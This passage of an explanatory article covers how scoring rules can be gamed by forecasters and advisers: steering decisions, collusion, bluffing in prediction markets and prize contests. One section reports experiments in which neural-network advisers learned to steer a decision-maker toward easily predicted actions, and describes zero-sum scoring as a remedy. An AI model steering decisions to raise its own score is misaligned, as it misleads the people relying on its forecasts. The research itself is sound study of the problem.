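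Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such steering if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. The adviser needs to know only how the hospital chooses and which option she can predict better, not how forecasts affect the world in general.

A rule that favours good outcomes can work. Hudson describes a 2020 proposal by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which the adviser picks the action and receives a share of the benefit. Boeken and colleagues' second remedy adds a suitably scaled proper score to such a share, which also gives the adviser a reason to state accurate probabilities. For example, the hospital could pay a dollar for each survivor plus the quadratic score. If the patient's chance of survival is s, an honest adviser's expected payment is 1 + s², which always rises with s. The hospital has to say what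 it values, which is easy when the only concern is one patient's survival but hard when a decision has many consequences.

If the decision-maker doesn't want to specify her values, she can randomise. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that an adviser will be honest about every action if every action has some chance of being taken and the decision-maker divides the score by the probability with which she chose the action. Suppose the hospital follows the better-looking forecast 95% of the time and chooses the other option 5% of the time, when it multiplies the adviser's payment by 20. Each forecast then adds its full expected score to the adviser's expected pay, whichever option the hospital favours. She expects 0.84 + 0.91 = 1.75 if she is honest, and claiming that the risk with extra care is 0.95 would lower that by 0.56.

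To get honest forecasts this way, the hospital knowingly withholds care from one patient in twenty. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each action. Making the bad choice rarer doesn't solve the problem for an AI adviser, because the adviser would then need correspondingly more training data.

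### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson's own solution uses two or more advisers and no random choice. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If two advisers make the same forecasts, both get nothing whether or not the patient receives care. Neither has a reason to steer the hospital towards a predictable outcome, because that would raise her rival's score as much as her own.

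The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, and chooses the best. Suppose both advisers say that the risk with extra care is 0.95. The hospital withholds care, and both earn zero. If either switched to the honest forecast of 0.2, the hospital would provide care and that adviser would beat her rival by 0.56. If an adviser instead makes a bad action look too good, her rival can forecast it honestly without changing the hospital's choice, and again outscore her. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this.

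The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. It also guarantees strict honesty only about the chosen action. An adviser can say something false about an action that isn't taken, as long as the error isn't so large that a rival could gain by exposing it. Hudson extends the guarantee to more actions by having the decision-maker randomise among those she would be willing to take.

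Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions and could learn from their effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the networks steered the decision-maker towards actions whose results were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to do it. These results show that zero-sum scoring can work, but not how often AI systems will need it, because the environment was artificial and the simulation deliberately rewarded manipulation.

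### Advisers who care about the decision

An adviser may want a particular decision for reasons unrelated to her score. Suppose a firm will build a factory if a consultant puts the chance of high demand at 0.5 or more. The factory doesn't affect demand, the quadratic rule pays her up to $1,000, and she will get $50 of extra work if the firm builds. If she believes 0.4, reporting 0.5 costs her $10 in expected score but earns her $50. She will exaggerate whenever her belief is between about 0.28 and 0.5.

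Raising the payment for accuracy narrows this range but can't eliminate it, since a consultant who believes 0.49 loses only 10 cents by reporting 0.5. To exaggerate in this way, she has to know the firm's threshold. If the firm also knows her interest, it can require a report of 0.72 before it builds. She will then report 0.72 if her belief is between 0.5 and 0.72, and report honestly otherwise. Some of her reports are inflated, but the firm builds in the right cases. The firm could instead pay her $50 whenever it doesn't build, which removes her interest in the decision and restores honest reports. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Craig Boutilier, 2012) analyses compensation of this kind.

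Zero-sum scoring is also vulnerable to outside interests. Two advisers who both want the hospital to save money can each say that extra care is useless, and neither loses any score because they agree. The scheme then relies on one of them caring more about the score she would gain by disagreeing than about the hospital's savings.

### Forecasters who agree on a report

Forecasters can also profit by coordinating their reports, without influencing the event. Suppose one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.5 and another believes it is 0.9, and the weather service pays each by the quadratic rule. They agree to both report 0.7.

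| Outcome | Total squared error if honest | Total squared error if both report 0.7 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Dry | 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 | 0.08 |

The two forecasters gain a total of 8 cents by both reporting their average, whatever the weather. When two reports each differ from their average by d, their total squared error is always 2d² higher than if both equaled the average. Here d is 0.2, so the difference is 0.08. Under the logarithmic rule, both forecasters would report 0.75, and their total score would rise by 0.22 in either case.

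Each forecaster expects, by her own belief, to earn 4 cents less by reporting 0.7 than by reporting honestly. She would refuse the deal if she were paid only her own score, so the forecasters have to pool their payments. Each can then take what her honest report would have earned, and they can split the remaining 8 cents.

SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter showed in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2011) that strictly proper rules in general allow such deals between people with different beliefs. They noted that an intermediary could organise the coalition and make a guaranteed profit. He could promise each forecaster the usual score for an honest report, submit 0.7 for both and keep the difference. This would work even if he knew nothing about the weather and the forecasters didn't know they were colluding.

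Two forecasters who compare notes may come to agree that the chance is 0.7, in which case both can honestly report it. They are colluding only if they both report 0.7 while still disagreeing. Under the quadratic rule, the weather service then still learns their average belief, but it can't see that they disagree. Paying forecasters based on how their scores compare doesn't always prevent this. If each of three forecasters receives her score minus the average of the other two scores, the pair who report 0.7 gain 4 cents at the third one's expense. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2022 that a strictly proper scheme can rule out any guaranteed gain from collusion. Under their scheme, a group's total payment depends on its members' reports only through their average, and changing that average lowers the total in at least one outcome.

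### Bluffing in prediction markets

A market scoring rule pays each trader her own score minus the score of the forecast she replaces. A trader who will act only once should report her belief, but one who can return later may do better by misleading the others and then correcting their forecasts.

Suppose a merger goes ahead only if two companies' boards both approve. Alice knows how the first board voted and Bob knows how the second did. Each vote was equally likely to go either way, so the market's probability of a merger starts at 0.25. Alice forecasts, then Bob, then Alice again. If her board voted no, an honest forecast moves the market to 0 and earns her 0.0625 under the quadratic rule. She could instead bluff by forecasting 0.5, as she would after a yes vote, which loses her 0.1875. But half the time Bob's board voted yes, and if he trusts her, he moves the market to 1. She then moves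 it to 0 and earns 1. On average the bluff earns her 0.3125, five times as much as the honest forecast.

She needs to know that she will have another turn, and that Bob will believe her and act before the market closes. If Bob expects bluffs, he will give her forecasts less weight, but then honest forecasts also convey less.

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010), by Yiling Chen and colleagues, shows when traders will be honest in markets with a logarithmic rule. Honest trading at every turn isn't an equilibrium if traders' pieces of information are independent of each other, like the two votes. It is the only equilibrium if the number of turns is limited and the pieces are independent given the outcome, like separate noisy measurements of the same thing.

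The best time to report differs because votes gain value when combined, while measurements partly repeat each other. In the merger example, the first vote revealed is worth 0.0625 on average and the second is worth 0.125, so a trader earns more by going last. If each trader instead has a test that is right 80% of the time about an event with even odds, the first result is worth 0.09 and the second only 0.042, so a trader earns more by reporting at once. Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the payments over time to reduce the gain from waiting and bluffing.

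### Contests with one prize

A proper scoring rule also no longer guarantees that honest reporting is best when only the top scorer wins a prize. Suppose two forecasters both believe that rain has probability 0.7, and the one with the higher quadratic score wins. If both report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 0.71 instead, she wins if it rains, which raises her chance to 70%. Her rival can then report 0.72 for the same reason. Unless both report 1, at least one of them can improve her chances by changing her report.

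In a larger contest, some entrants will forecast low instead of high. If four people who all think rain is 70% likely report 1, each wins a quarter of the time. If one of them reports anything lower, that person wins whenever it stays dry, which is 30% of the time. The organiser may therefore receive a low forecast from someone who thinks rain is likely.

Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this incentive in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) and found that forecasters who want to beat their rivals tend to report more extreme probabilities. The strategy depends on rank mattering more than the score, and it requires an entrant to guess what her rivals will report. In the two-person contest, someone who reports 0.71 because she expects her rival to report 0.7 will win only on dry days if the rival actually reports 0.8.

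Organisers can restore honesty by giving every entrant a chance of the prize that rises in proportion to her score. With two entrants scored by the quadratic rule, the first could win with probability ½(1 + her score − her rival's score). She can't affect her rival's score, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, whatever she thinks her rival will report. Jens Witkowski and colleagues introduced a mechanism of this type in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). But the better forecaster often loses. If one entrant gives rain a probability of 0.7, the other gives it 0.5, and it rains, the first has only a 58% chance of the prize. Their second mechanism almost certainly picks the best forecaster when there are enough events, but it gives entrants an incentive to be honest only if learning about one event doesn't change their beliefs about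 the others.
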